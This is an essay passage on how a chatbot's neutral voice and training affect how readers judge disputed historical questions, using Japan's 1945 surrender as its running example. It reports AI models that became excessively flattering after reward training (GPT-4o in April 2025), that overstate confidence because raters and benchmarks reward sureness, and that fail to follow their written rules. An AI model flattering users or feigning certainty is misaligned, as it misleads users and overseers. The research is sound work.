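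Readers can rate a text lower and still be influenced by it just as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy proposals and found them about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading AI-written article affected participants' reasoning whether they thought a human or AI had written it. Warning them beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's effect, while correcting its misleading claims did. This suggests that saying what a one-sided account of Japan's surrender leaves out would help more than labeling it as AI-written.

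The text itself may affect trust more than the label saying who wrote it. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people trusted health information from a language model more than information written by humans, whichever label it carried. They also trusted information more when the label named a human professional. The experiment does not show why they trusted the model's writing more, though its clarity, length or even tone could be the reason.

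All this makes the machine heuristic a poor general explanation of why people believe chatbots, but neutrality may still matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, changed people's views of ChatGPT's neutrality before they talked to it. Their 2,144 American participants each held a misconception about economics, such as that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth, and ChatGPT argued for the view that most academic economists hold.

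Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the side of the party they opposed. The strongest version also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced the change in participants' beliefs by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) compared with people who saw no warning. A milder version reduced it by 23%. Both versions reduced persuasion significantly more than a notice that AI has biases which companies try to correct.

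People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, somewhat as Paxton's students did when the author was visible. Here that was mostly a loss, because the chatbot was defending a view with strong expert support. On a question that divides historians, more argument from the reader might be an improvement. The experiment shows that a reputation for neutrality helps a chatbot persuade people, though the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect without that reputation. However, the warnings only changed what people believed about ChatGPT's politics and did not change its writing voice.

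### Experiments that changed how a chatbot writes

A few experiments have changed the chatbot's manner instead of its label. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing voice. In the study, 955 people briefly debated GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Separately, they had the model either write in a neutral style or closely imitate human conversation.

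Neither the label nor the style significantly affected how much people changed their minds. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. This conflicts with the finding on labels by Ballot and colleagues, who suggest that people may care more about the source when the subject is their health, or may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiment. The supposed expert was also less clearly human in Boissin and colleagues' experiment. In what they wrote afterwards, 45% of participants in the expert group described a human, 21% suspected AI, and the rest did not write enough to tell.

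Style had no effect in this experiment, which is a reason not to assume that voice matters a great deal. But the "neutral" model still argued against a belief that people held, openly taking a side in a way that an encyclopaedia would not.

"Neutral" also means different things in other experiments. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a chatbot discussed self-driving cars in either a neutral or a complimentary manner, and either gave both sides or adapted to the user's opinion. The neutral chatbot seemed more authentic when it adapted to the user's opinion (4.09) than when it gave both sides (3.71), while the complimentary one seemed more authentic when it gave both sides. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), "neutral" refers to wording of medium certainty, such as "likely", between hedged and confident versions.

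Sounding authoritative may not increase trust much either. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), chatbots with different personalities talked to people about a charitable cause. More authoritative wording did not affect how much people trusted the chatbot, though a pessimistic attitude lowered trust by 0.22 points. This is only weak evidence about historical answers, because giving to charity is a very different decision from believing an account of the past.

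The German sunscreen experiment suggests that even the way an answer is displayed can affect how objective it seems. Half the participants saw the answers appear gradually, like a live chat, and the other half saw them all at once under headings. The gradual version seemed more objective, whether the supposed source was a scientist or a chatbot. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought a static page would seem more like the work of a machine. It is evidently hard to guess which style readers will find impartial.

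### Separating voice, sources and disagreement

Nobody has yet shown that writing about a disputed historical question in a neutral voice makes it seem more settled than it is. Wineburg's study of students and the criticism of neutral language by Murray-Rust and colleagues make this effect plausible, but the experiments with enough participants tested something else. We don't know how large the effect is, if it exists, or whether it depends on the answer also saying that historians disagree.

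An experiment could test this by keeping the historical content the same and varying three things independently. For example, every version of an answer about Japan's surrender could favour the Soviet explanation and give the same facts in the same order. The versions would differ in whether they use an impersonal voice or that of a visible author, whether they link to sources, and whether they include a sentence saying that specialists disagree. This makes eight versions, and each participant would read one.

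The hardest part would be changing only the voice. If the impersonal version is "The Soviet attack did most to bring about the surrender" and the personal one is "I think the Soviet attack did most", the second is also less certain. "I am convinced that" might be a closer match, and researchers could check with other readers that both versions sound equally sure. Attributing the claim to Hasegawa would also change more than the voice, because it would tell readers where the claim came from. Readers may also find it odd for a chatbot to use "I" and have convictions about the surrender. Researchers could add versions that credit the same words to a historian, to see whether that changes the result.

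After reading, participants would say how settled they thought the question was. As in the test based on Koehler's method, they would also estimate how specialists divide on it, and on another question where historians agree. They would rate their trust in the answer separately, because a reader can trust an answer that leaves the question open. The researchers could also record whether participants opened a link or asked for another view.

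Researchers would need about 1,600 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of voice of 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the effect that Shu and colleagues found for the default AI account. They would need about 6,400 for the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the effect of voice with a dispute statement and its effect without one. They should also use several historical questions, because a result from one text about one war might not hold for other texts.

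That last comparison matters most for chatbots. If an impersonal answer makes people overestimate agreement among historians, but one sentence about the dispute corrects the mistake, companies could keep the impersonal voice and add the sentence. If readers still overestimate agreement after reading it, companies would have to change the voice.

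## How training and written rules produce a neutral voice

To change a chatbot's voice, a company has to change how it trains or instructs the model. A model trained only to predict text has no fixed voice. It matches the style of the text it is given, continuing a forum quarrel about Hiroshima as a quarrel and a textbook chapter as a textbook. Later training teaches it to answer questions in calm, impersonal prose, and companies write rules against sharing political opinions. These rules usually also require it to admit uncertainty, but raters and tests often reward it for sounding sure.

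### Learning to answer like an assistant

OpenAI described the basic training method in a 2022 paper about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers to requests, and the training program adjusted the model's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. If the samples explain Japan's surrender in the third person, without links or the word "I", the model learns to imitate that style, even without a written rule about voice.

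After imitation comes preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers that raters prefer. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best. People can't rate every answer the model will write during training, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The difference between two scores gives the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

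P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here e is about 2.718. Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The training program then makes high-scoring answers more probable, but penalizes the model for moving too far from how it wrote after the imitation stage.

A company can apply written rules at either stage by asking its contractors to follow them when they write samples or compare answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has a model compare answers against written principles, a method it introduced in 2022 as constitutional AI.

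### How a slight dislike of hedging grows

Suppose two answers about Japan's surrender are identical, except that one says the Soviet attack "probably" mattered more than the bombs and the other leaves out "probably". Suppose also that raters pick the confident version 55% of the time. The formula then gives that version a score 0.2 points higher. Nobody would notice such a small preference from a few choices, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

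The effect of the lean depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If the program balances reward against penalty perfectly, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. If the earlier model wrote both versions equally often, the odds of the confident version become (55 ÷ 45)^(1/β).

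| β | How often the model writes the confident version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

Published experiments often use values of 0.1 or less. At 0.1, training multiplies the raters' slight preference by itself ten times, and "probably" nearly disappears. Real training never reaches this perfect balance, and an answer's score depends on much more than one word, so the percentages only illustrate how a habit can become almost universal in a model's prose even when no rater felt strongly about it.

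The same arithmetic could also make answers more honest. If the raters were specialists who preferred the answer with "probably" 70% of the time, a model with β at 0.1 would almost always include the word. But most raters are not specialists in the Pacific War, and someone with a few minutes to compare two accounts of August 1945 may have little to go on except how clear and sure each one sounds.

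### Evidence that raters and reward models penalize doubt

The 55% is invented, but real raters seem to lean this way. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined collections of human choices that developers use for preference training and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. The models they tested rarely expressed doubt unprompted. When the models were told to state their confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong.

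Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models tended to give higher scores to answers that came with a high confidence rating, whether or not the answers were good. Training a language model on those scores made it more likely to overstate its confidence.

Both findings are from 2024. A later test suggests that replacing human raters with models does not remove the problem. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested models that grade other models' answers. All the grading models, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers containing expressions of certainty or doubt, and the bias was stronger for doubt.

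A reward model can give low scores to admitted doubt and still give high scores to vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and similar judges on pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. The judges chose the version with more of the feature over 60% of the time, and their preferences conflicted with people's in about 40% of cases. "Several factors contributed to Japan's surrender" might score well with such a judge. The sentence admits no doubt and makes almost no specific claim, so it sounds authoritative and balanced, but it leaves out what Frank and Hasegawa disagree about.

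Researchers can correct a reward model's bias once they know about it. Leng and colleagues tried two methods. One trains the reward model on answers with confidence ratings attached, so it learns to reward high confidence only when the answer is good. The other adjusts the reward scores during training. Both made two small models better calibrated without much effect on the quality of their answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases they found by adding training pairs in which the longer or vaguer answer is rated lower. A company could add similar pairs for history, in which a confident account of a disputed cause is rated lower than one that mentions the dispute.

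### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Tests with answer keys also push models towards confidence, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI. Most widely used benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly therefore averages 0.3 points if it guesses and scores zero if it admits it doesn't know. Developers compete on these benchmarks, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess. Training that rewards a model only for matching an answer key encourages guessing directly.

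A penalty for wrong answers removes it. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × c

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and deducts c points for a wrong answer. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected score of zero when c is 3/7, or about 0.43. With any larger penalty, the model scores better on average by admitting that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a mistake. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of one point, and a threshold of 75% means a penalty of three. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

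In an example OpenAI published with the paper, its model o4-mini got 24% of the short factual questions on a test right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by right answers alone puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes. Subtracting even a twentieth of a point for each mistake would reverse the order.

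A model can state how sure it is instead of declining to answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give a confidence q with each answer and rewarded them by the formula c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right loses 0.27 points on average if it says it is 90% sure, and gains 0.09 if it says 30%. Training on this reward made models better calibrated without making them less accurate, while ordinary training, which rewards only correctness, made calibration worse.

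None of these fixes is enough for a disputed question, because they all depend on a correct answer key. Suppose a test asks what made Japan surrender, and the key lists only "the atomic bombs". A model that replies that specialists disagree will get no credit, and a grader might even penalize it for a mistake. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, a model that had learned what the key contains would score highest by answering "the atomic bombs" with 100% confidence. Test writers would have to accept a description of the dispute as the right answer. They would also need to include questions on which historians agree, or a model could score well by calling everything disputed.

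### OpenAI's Model Spec

Companies also write down how they want their models to answer. In the October 2025 version of its public rulebook, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to take an objective point of view by default. On topics with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and give each view attention according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. This resembles Wikipedia's rule but considers evidence as well as prominence. The model should provide citations "when appropriate" and avoid subjective terms unless it quotes someone or cites a specific source. Where there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly "without resorting to false neutrality".

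These rules require much more than an even tone, but their sample answers set a lower standard. On affirmative action, the model may report what "proponents argue" and "critics believe" without naming anyone. The historical examples include the Tiananmen Square massacre, arguments in favour of Stalin, and the causes of the First World War. For the war, the approved answer opens "By most accounts, the war was caused by a number of factors". Historians have argued for a century about how much Germany was to blame, but a reader can't tell from that opening whose accounts are meant. The example is for spoken conversation, where links are no use, but the model could still name a historian.

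The Tiananmen example is better. The approved answer calls the event a massacre and explains that China censors discussion of it, while answers that change the subject break the rules. A model that followed this example would report that a government denies an event, without treating the denial as a rival account of what happened.

Under a separate OpenAI rule, the model should mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does. OpenAI's list of kinds of uncertainty includes questions with no definitive answer, among them historical counterfactuals such as whether Japan would have surrendered without the bombs. By default the model should use everyday phrases like "I think" instead of percentages, though it may give a range for an uncertain number. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, OpenAI's approved answer describes what reports suggest and adds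 that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI rejects both stating the motive as fact and replying that it is all speculation. The approved approach would also suit a question about Truman's motives.

OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. This order seems sensible, but it doesn't determine how often a model should hedge. The table gives two sets of invented scores that both fit this order.

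| Outcome | Large penalty for false confidence | Small penalty for false confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −0.6 |

With the large penalty, a model does best by declining when its chance of being right is below about 42%, hedging between 42% and 83%, and answering confidently above that. With the small penalty, it does best by declining below 37.5% and answering confidently otherwise, without ever hedging. Two companies could therefore publish the same ranking but train models with very different voices.

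OpenAI also gives its rules different strengths. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override the rules on objectivity and truthfulness, while context can also change defaults such as tone. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the section on expressing uncertainty is one of these weaker defaults, although the stronger rule against lying also includes an instruction to clarify uncertainty when needed. A business that builds on OpenAI's models can override the objectivity rule, and its users may not know. A ministry could therefore probably run a history chatbot that gives only the official account, unless this broke OpenAI's policies on deception. OpenAI promises not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT.

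On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced this version of its Model Spec with one organized around five values, including honesty and transparency, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the model may take a side when a user asks it to and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now explicitly includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

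The new version also drops most of the style rules, including a warning against "excessive hedging" and disclaimers. The warning was reasonable, since a phrase like "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" is uninformative, but a rater in a hurry could easily apply it to a useful sentence about a dispute. Deleting the warning does not undo a habit that models have already learned from it.

### Anthropic's constitution

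Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. But the two companies want their models to handle uncertainty in much the same way. Anthropic wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to follow the evidence even when it contradicts an official scientific or government body.

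On politics and other divisive subjects, Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should use neutral terms, give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its opinions on the most heated ones. It should be able to make the strongest case for a view it does not hold, in words the view's supporters would recognize. Anthropic adds that this does not excuse false balance. Claude should be reticent when informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and plain when the evidence is clear. This describes well how the surrender debate differs from Holocaust denial. These passages set standards for confidence and balance, but they don't require links or the names of the people who hold each view.

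Anthropic's tests of its Claude models show why even-handedness and acknowledgement of opposing views should be measured separately. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as arguments for the Democratic and Republican approaches to health care. A model then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, and whether each acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed 95% of the time but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 94% and 28%.

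Part of this gap arose because many of the requests were for one side's case, and both models are now old. But a model could score perfectly on even-handedness by writing an equally confident essay for whichever side a user prefers. One user might get a persuasive case that the atomic bomb made Japan surrender, and another an equally persuasive case that the Soviet attack did, and neither would learn that specialists disagree.

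### A memo for government buyers

The US government has its own rules for the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of its complaints was that an AI system had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo also known as M-26-04, tells federal agencies how to apply the order.

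Agencies must put two principles into new contracts for language models. Under "truth-seeking", a model must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation could lose its contract. The memo does not regulate chatbots that people use privately, though a company may find it easier to sell the government the same model it offers the public.

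A model can be accurate and still acknowledge uncertainty. For example, it can give the date of the Hiroshima bombing without qualification and admit that nobody knows what Kido told the emperor. But the wording on uncertainty fits missing or conflicting information better than conflicting interpretations, such as those of Frank and Hasegawa. Vought mentions information that is "subject to individual interpretation" only in a list of additional topics that an agency may ask a vendor about. The same optional list includes features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where its output comes from.

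The memo also leaves open who decides what is historically accurate. An official could report an accurate answer about a disputed event as ideological, or report a one-sided answer as only a failure to acknowledge uncertainty. If answers had to name the historians on each side, both the vendor and the agency would have something to check.

The table compares what the three sets of rules ask for. The entries for OpenAI describe the October 2025 version.

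| Rules | Sources | Naming who holds a view | Uncertainty | Tone and opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When appropriate | Describe significant views; cite or quote for subjective terms | Mention it when it matters to the user | Objective unless told otherwise |
| Anthropic | No general requirement | Give balanced information, but no requirement to name people | Match stated confidence to actual confidence | Neutral terms, few unprompted opinions |
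| Vought | Agencies may ask vendors about citation features | No requirement | Acknowledge incomplete or contradictory information | Neutral and nonpartisan |

### Whether models follow the rules

A written rule affects readers only if training makes the model follow it. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had GPT-4.1 write requests to test each rule, kept 20 per rule, and had models judge whether the answers complied. When tested against their own companies' rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 64%. The paper gives GPT-4.1's rate as 79% in one place and 74% in another.

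The researchers searched for requests that would strain the rules, so these rates do not apply to ordinary conversation. The averages also cover everything from optimism to the wording of refusals. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse than its average at avoiding political manipulation. The results also depend on the exact wording of the rules and on the judges, since Gemini was lenient and GPT-4.1 harsh. All the models are old, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since rewritten their rules. The test is still good evidence that publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it, but it does not measure how often a model breaks the rules on historical disputes.

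*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI has since built itself. OpenAI reports that compliance has risen over time, though a small part of the rise comes from judging older models by newer rules. But it admits that its models do not fully follow the Spec. It explains that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

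Preference training has already overridden a written rule at least once. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited. Ahmed and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed this partly on a new reward that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users also give fewer thumbs-up to answers that admit doubt, the same kind of reward could weaken the model's adherence to the rule on uncertainty. Far fewer people would complain than did about the flattery, because they wouldn't notice a missing "probably".

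### Opinion, doubt and attribution

Critics such as Murray-Rust and colleagues worry that neutral prose gives models more authority than they deserve. Whether training for neutrality is to blame depends on what that training removes. Take a sentence with an opinion, a hedge and a named source:

| Change | Sentence |
|---|---|
| None | I agree with Hasegawa that the Soviet attack probably did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. |
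| Remove the opinion | According to Hasegawa, the Soviet attack probably did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. |
| Remove the hedge | I agree with Hasegawa that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. |
| Remove the attribution | I think the Soviet attack probably did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. |
| Remove all three | The Soviet attack did more than the bombs to make Japan surrender. |

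The last sentence sounds the most neutral but is the most one-sided, because it takes Hasegawa's side without mentioning that there is another. Leaving out the model's own opinion is enough for neutrality when historians agree, but on a disputed question the model must also keep the attribution to Hasegawa and add Frank's view.

Hedges and attributions disappear mostly for reasons other than training for political neutrality. Raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and tests with answer keys reward guessing. A model that answers from its weights has no record of where a claim came from, and it may have learned from sample answers that don't attribute their claims. A company could fix these problems and still train its model to be politically neutral.

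In practice, opinions, hedges and named historians are harder to separate. "I think" can express either an opinion or a doubt, and OpenAI recommends it for doubt. A rater who wants to discourage opinions may mark down both uses, which would teach the model to avoid the phrase. Raters may also judge neutrality by tone, because they need to know the subject to notice that an answer fails to name a relevant historian. Training for neutrality could therefore remove hedges and historians' names even though no rule requires it.

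Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Researchers could train three copies of one open model, penalizing personal opinions in the first, hedges in the second, and named sources in the third, then ask each copy about the same disputed events. If the copy penalized only for opinions also stopped hedging and naming historians, neutrality training would be partly responsible for answers that sound too sure. If it kept doing both, companies should look for the cause in their raters and answer keys instead. This test would measure only the model's prose, and experiments have yet to show that an impersonal voice makes a disputed account seem more settled to readers.

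## What an honest answer to a disputed historical question would contain

A company that wants its model to report historical disputes honestly first has to decide what a good answer contains. The evidence on readers, citations and training points to six requirements:

1. State what historians agree on. When a few claims carry a warning, readers tend to believe the rest, so they should not have to guess what is settled.
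2. Name the kind of dispute. New documents might settle a disagreement about a death toll, but they would do little to settle who deserves the credit for radio.
3. Attribute each position to a named historian or institution in the text itself, because few people open the links.
4. Describe how opinion divides and how anyone knows, for example from a poll or a review of the literature. If nobody has counted, admit it.
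5. Link each position to a page that sets it out, preferably one by somebody who holds it.
6. Describe the evidence that would change the debate.

The third requirement has the best support, which comes from records of how rarely people click. No experiment has tested the sixth, so it has the least support. The argument for it is that readers who learn that a dispute depends on a missing document can see why careful historians disagree. Nobody has tested all six together on readers.

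The list applies only to disputed claims. Someone who asks when the war ended needs a date and perhaps a link.

### Three answers to one question

Here are three invented answers to "Why did Japan surrender in 1945?", each about 100 words long. The first is a confident summary:

> Japan surrendered because the atomic bombs convinced its leaders that they could not continue the war. The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August, killing more than 100,000 people. Until then, the army had planned to inflict heavy losses on an American invasion force to win better terms. The bombs made that plan pointless because the United States could now destroy Japan without invading. The Soviet Union's entry into the war added to the pressure. Emperor Hirohito told his ministers to end the war, and the public heard of the surrender by radio on 15 August.

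The dates are right, and Asada or Frank might accept most of the rest. But a reader could wrongly conclude that historians agree about the bombs and that nobody thinks the Soviet attack was decisive. She also could not tell that the explanation is the view of particular historians.

The second answer gives two sides without weighing them:

> Historians disagree about why Japan surrendered. Some argue that the atomic bombs forced its leaders to give up by showing that the United States could destroy the country without invading it. They cite Emperor Hirohito's radio broadcast, which mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb". Others argue that the bombs were unnecessary because Japan was already close to surrendering. They cite Japan's attempt to negotiate through Moscow and senior American commanders who thought the war was already won.

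This answer could leave a reader with a worse picture than the first one does, even though it would pass most audits because it acknowledges a dispute in its first sentence. She might think specialists are evenly divided over whether Japan was about to surrender, when Asada, Frank and Hasegawa all believe it was not. She also would not learn that the Soviet Union attacked.

The third answer tries to meet the requirements. In a chatbot, each historian's name would link to a page where he makes his argument.

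> Two atomic bombs and a Soviet attack led Emperor Hirohito to break a deadlock among his ministers and choose surrender. Historians disagree about which did more to change his mind. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank credit the bombs, citing his recorded words. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa credits the Soviet attack, citing the timing of the government's decisions. All three agree that both mattered. Gar Alperovitz argues that Japan was about to surrender anyway, but the other three, who studied the debates in Tokyo more closely, reject this. I found no poll showing which explanation more historians accept. No known document settles the emperor's reasons, so a new record of his private talks that week could change the debate.

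This answer can mislead too. A reader might think that only four historians have worked on the question, or remember only that "nobody knows", although historians agree on a great deal. The answer also leaves out the dates and the death toll, which the first answer had room for.

### How to answer a question about denial

The same method would do harm if a system applied it to every claim that somebody denies. Before it lists positions, it has to check whether the evidence leaves any serious doubt. Suppose a user asks whether the Holocaust really happened:

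> Yes. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews. The evidence includes German records, testimony from perpetrators and survivors, the remains of the camps, and population counts from before and after the war.

The answer presents no second position. It also doesn't say that "most historians" believe the murders happened, because that would make an established fact sound like an opinion. The links would lead to archives and museums. If the user repeats a denier's argument, the answer should explain what is wrong with it. It could also mention the London judgment against David Irving, so that denial appears as something deniers did rather than as a rival account.

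The same approach works when the denial comes from a government. An answer about the Kyshtym disaster should describe the Soviet cover-up as well as the explosion, because the cover-up is part of the history.

A model can be comparatively accurate and still tend to err by giving both sides. Ortu and colleagues classified the texts that their judges did not rate as closer to the factual account. False balance, or going along with a request for opposing views, made up 28.5% of these texts for GPT-4.1-mini and 44.7% for Grok-3-mini, although Grok-3-mini had the fewest texts in this group overall.

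### How a system could find and check the positions

A system cannot rely on the model's memory to detect disputes, since even the strongest models Pan and colleagues tested often recalled only one of two versions of a fact.

A search using the user's own words may return top results that all share one view, so *DIVERGE* (2026) writes a separate search for each viewpoint. It starts from a possible answer and writes a question that the answer would fit. For Hasegawa's explanation, the system might search for "Did the Soviet declaration of war make Japan surrender?" A search built this way from a false claim will find pages that support the claim, so the system still has to judge what it finds.

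Next, the system should group the pages by position. It could adapt the method Pan and colleagues used to build their test. They had a model label pairs of pages as agreeing about a fact, contradicting each other about it, or discussing different things, and then gathered the pages that backed each side. Twelve retrieved pages make only 66 pairs to compare. The system would also have to trace where each page got its claim, so that it counts a repeated source only once.

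Two contradictory pages are not enough to show a dispute. Pan and colleagues began with 4,127 apparent contradictions and wrote two questions about each. Only 1,094 of the 8,254 questions remained after their checks and the removal of duplicates. A system that reported a dispute whenever two pages differed would raise many false alarms.

The system should also search in the languages of the parties, which for Japan's surrender means at least Japanese, Russian and English. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) tested this on territorial disputes, using Wikipedia articles in 49 languages. Models given articles in several languages answered more consistently and with less geopolitical bias than models given articles only in the language of the question. Territorial disputes are a good comparison for national history because each side often has its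 own account. But a wider search can bring in more state propaganda, so the system needs to identify government sources.

The last step is to check every attribution. A prompt in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) shows how, by having a model sort passages into those that support a whole claim, support part of it, refute it or are irrelevant. The claim passes only if the passages establish all of it. A sentence that gives Hasegawa's view and adds that most historians share it would fail if his own essay were the only source. The prompt also tells the model to cite both sides of a conflict and not to favor a side just because its passages are repeated or copied. Models still can't reliably judge whether a page supports a claim, so a person should check the answers to the most sensitive questions.

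### Warning the model that its sources may conflict

A method that takes much less work is to warn the model, in its instructions, to look for contradictions. In *WikiContradict*, models answered 48 questions from two contradictory Wikipedia passages, and people judged the answers. The warning raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 21 for Llama 3 70B, but only from 3 to 5 for GPT-4.

Most of Llama's gain came from open contradictions. It did much worse when it had to work out that the passages disagreed. For example, one passage gives how many people survived the sinking of the Lusitania, while the other gives only how many were aboard and how many died. Historians' disagreements are often hidden in a similar way, because two accounts can conflict without mentioning each other.

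Patel and Anand (2024), in *Factuality or Fiction?*, tried a similar prompt on questions with more than one valid answer. The prompt raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's responses that included two valid answers from 38% to 53% on one set of questions and from 2% to 90% on another. A prompt can evidently make a large difference when the only problem is that the model stops after one answer. But finding two answers is easier than describing a dispute, and the models tested are now old.

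In a harder test, telling newer models to acknowledge conflicts helped little. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contentious subjects and asked for three-paragraph reports. They split each report into single claims and compared every claim with every page. In GPT-5.4 Mini's reports, 51.3% of the claims were supported by some pages and contradicted by others. Telling the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this to 50.4%, and detailed rules about hedging and attribution lowered it to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the figure from 53.9% to 55.8%.

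The scoring may understate the improvement. Liu and colleagues suspect that detailed rules lead models to write "A reports X; B reports Y", which the measure can count as two one-sided claims. The third answer about Japan might score poorly for the same reason. The measure also treats all pages as equally reliable. If nine archives documented the Holocaust and one website denied it, the measure would count the murders as a claim with conflicting evidence.

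Showing a model the specific conflicts between its sources worked better than giving it general instructions. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, used a program to list the conflicts between the retrieved pages, and asked the models to answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to consider the evidence. On questions where the program had found a conflict, the model corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

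One of the spoiled answers shows the danger of judging a claim by how many pages repeat it. Asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first correctly answered that only importing and selling it are. It then switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too. A popular myth about the past could mislead a model in the same way.

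### Google's test of conflicting search results

A model also needs to identify why its sources conflict, because the right response depends on the reason. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions and an average of about nine web pages per question from Google's results. Two trained annotators read the pages and sorted each question by the reason for any conflict, and a third reviewed their decisions.

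The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, responded in the right way in three tests. In the first, it simply answered. In the second, it named the kind of conflict before answering. In the third, the researchers told it the kind of conflict.

| What the pages show | Right response | Simply answered | Named the conflict first | Knew the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer plainly | 78% | 75% | 90% |
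| Several compatible answers | Combine them | 83% | 83% | 95% |
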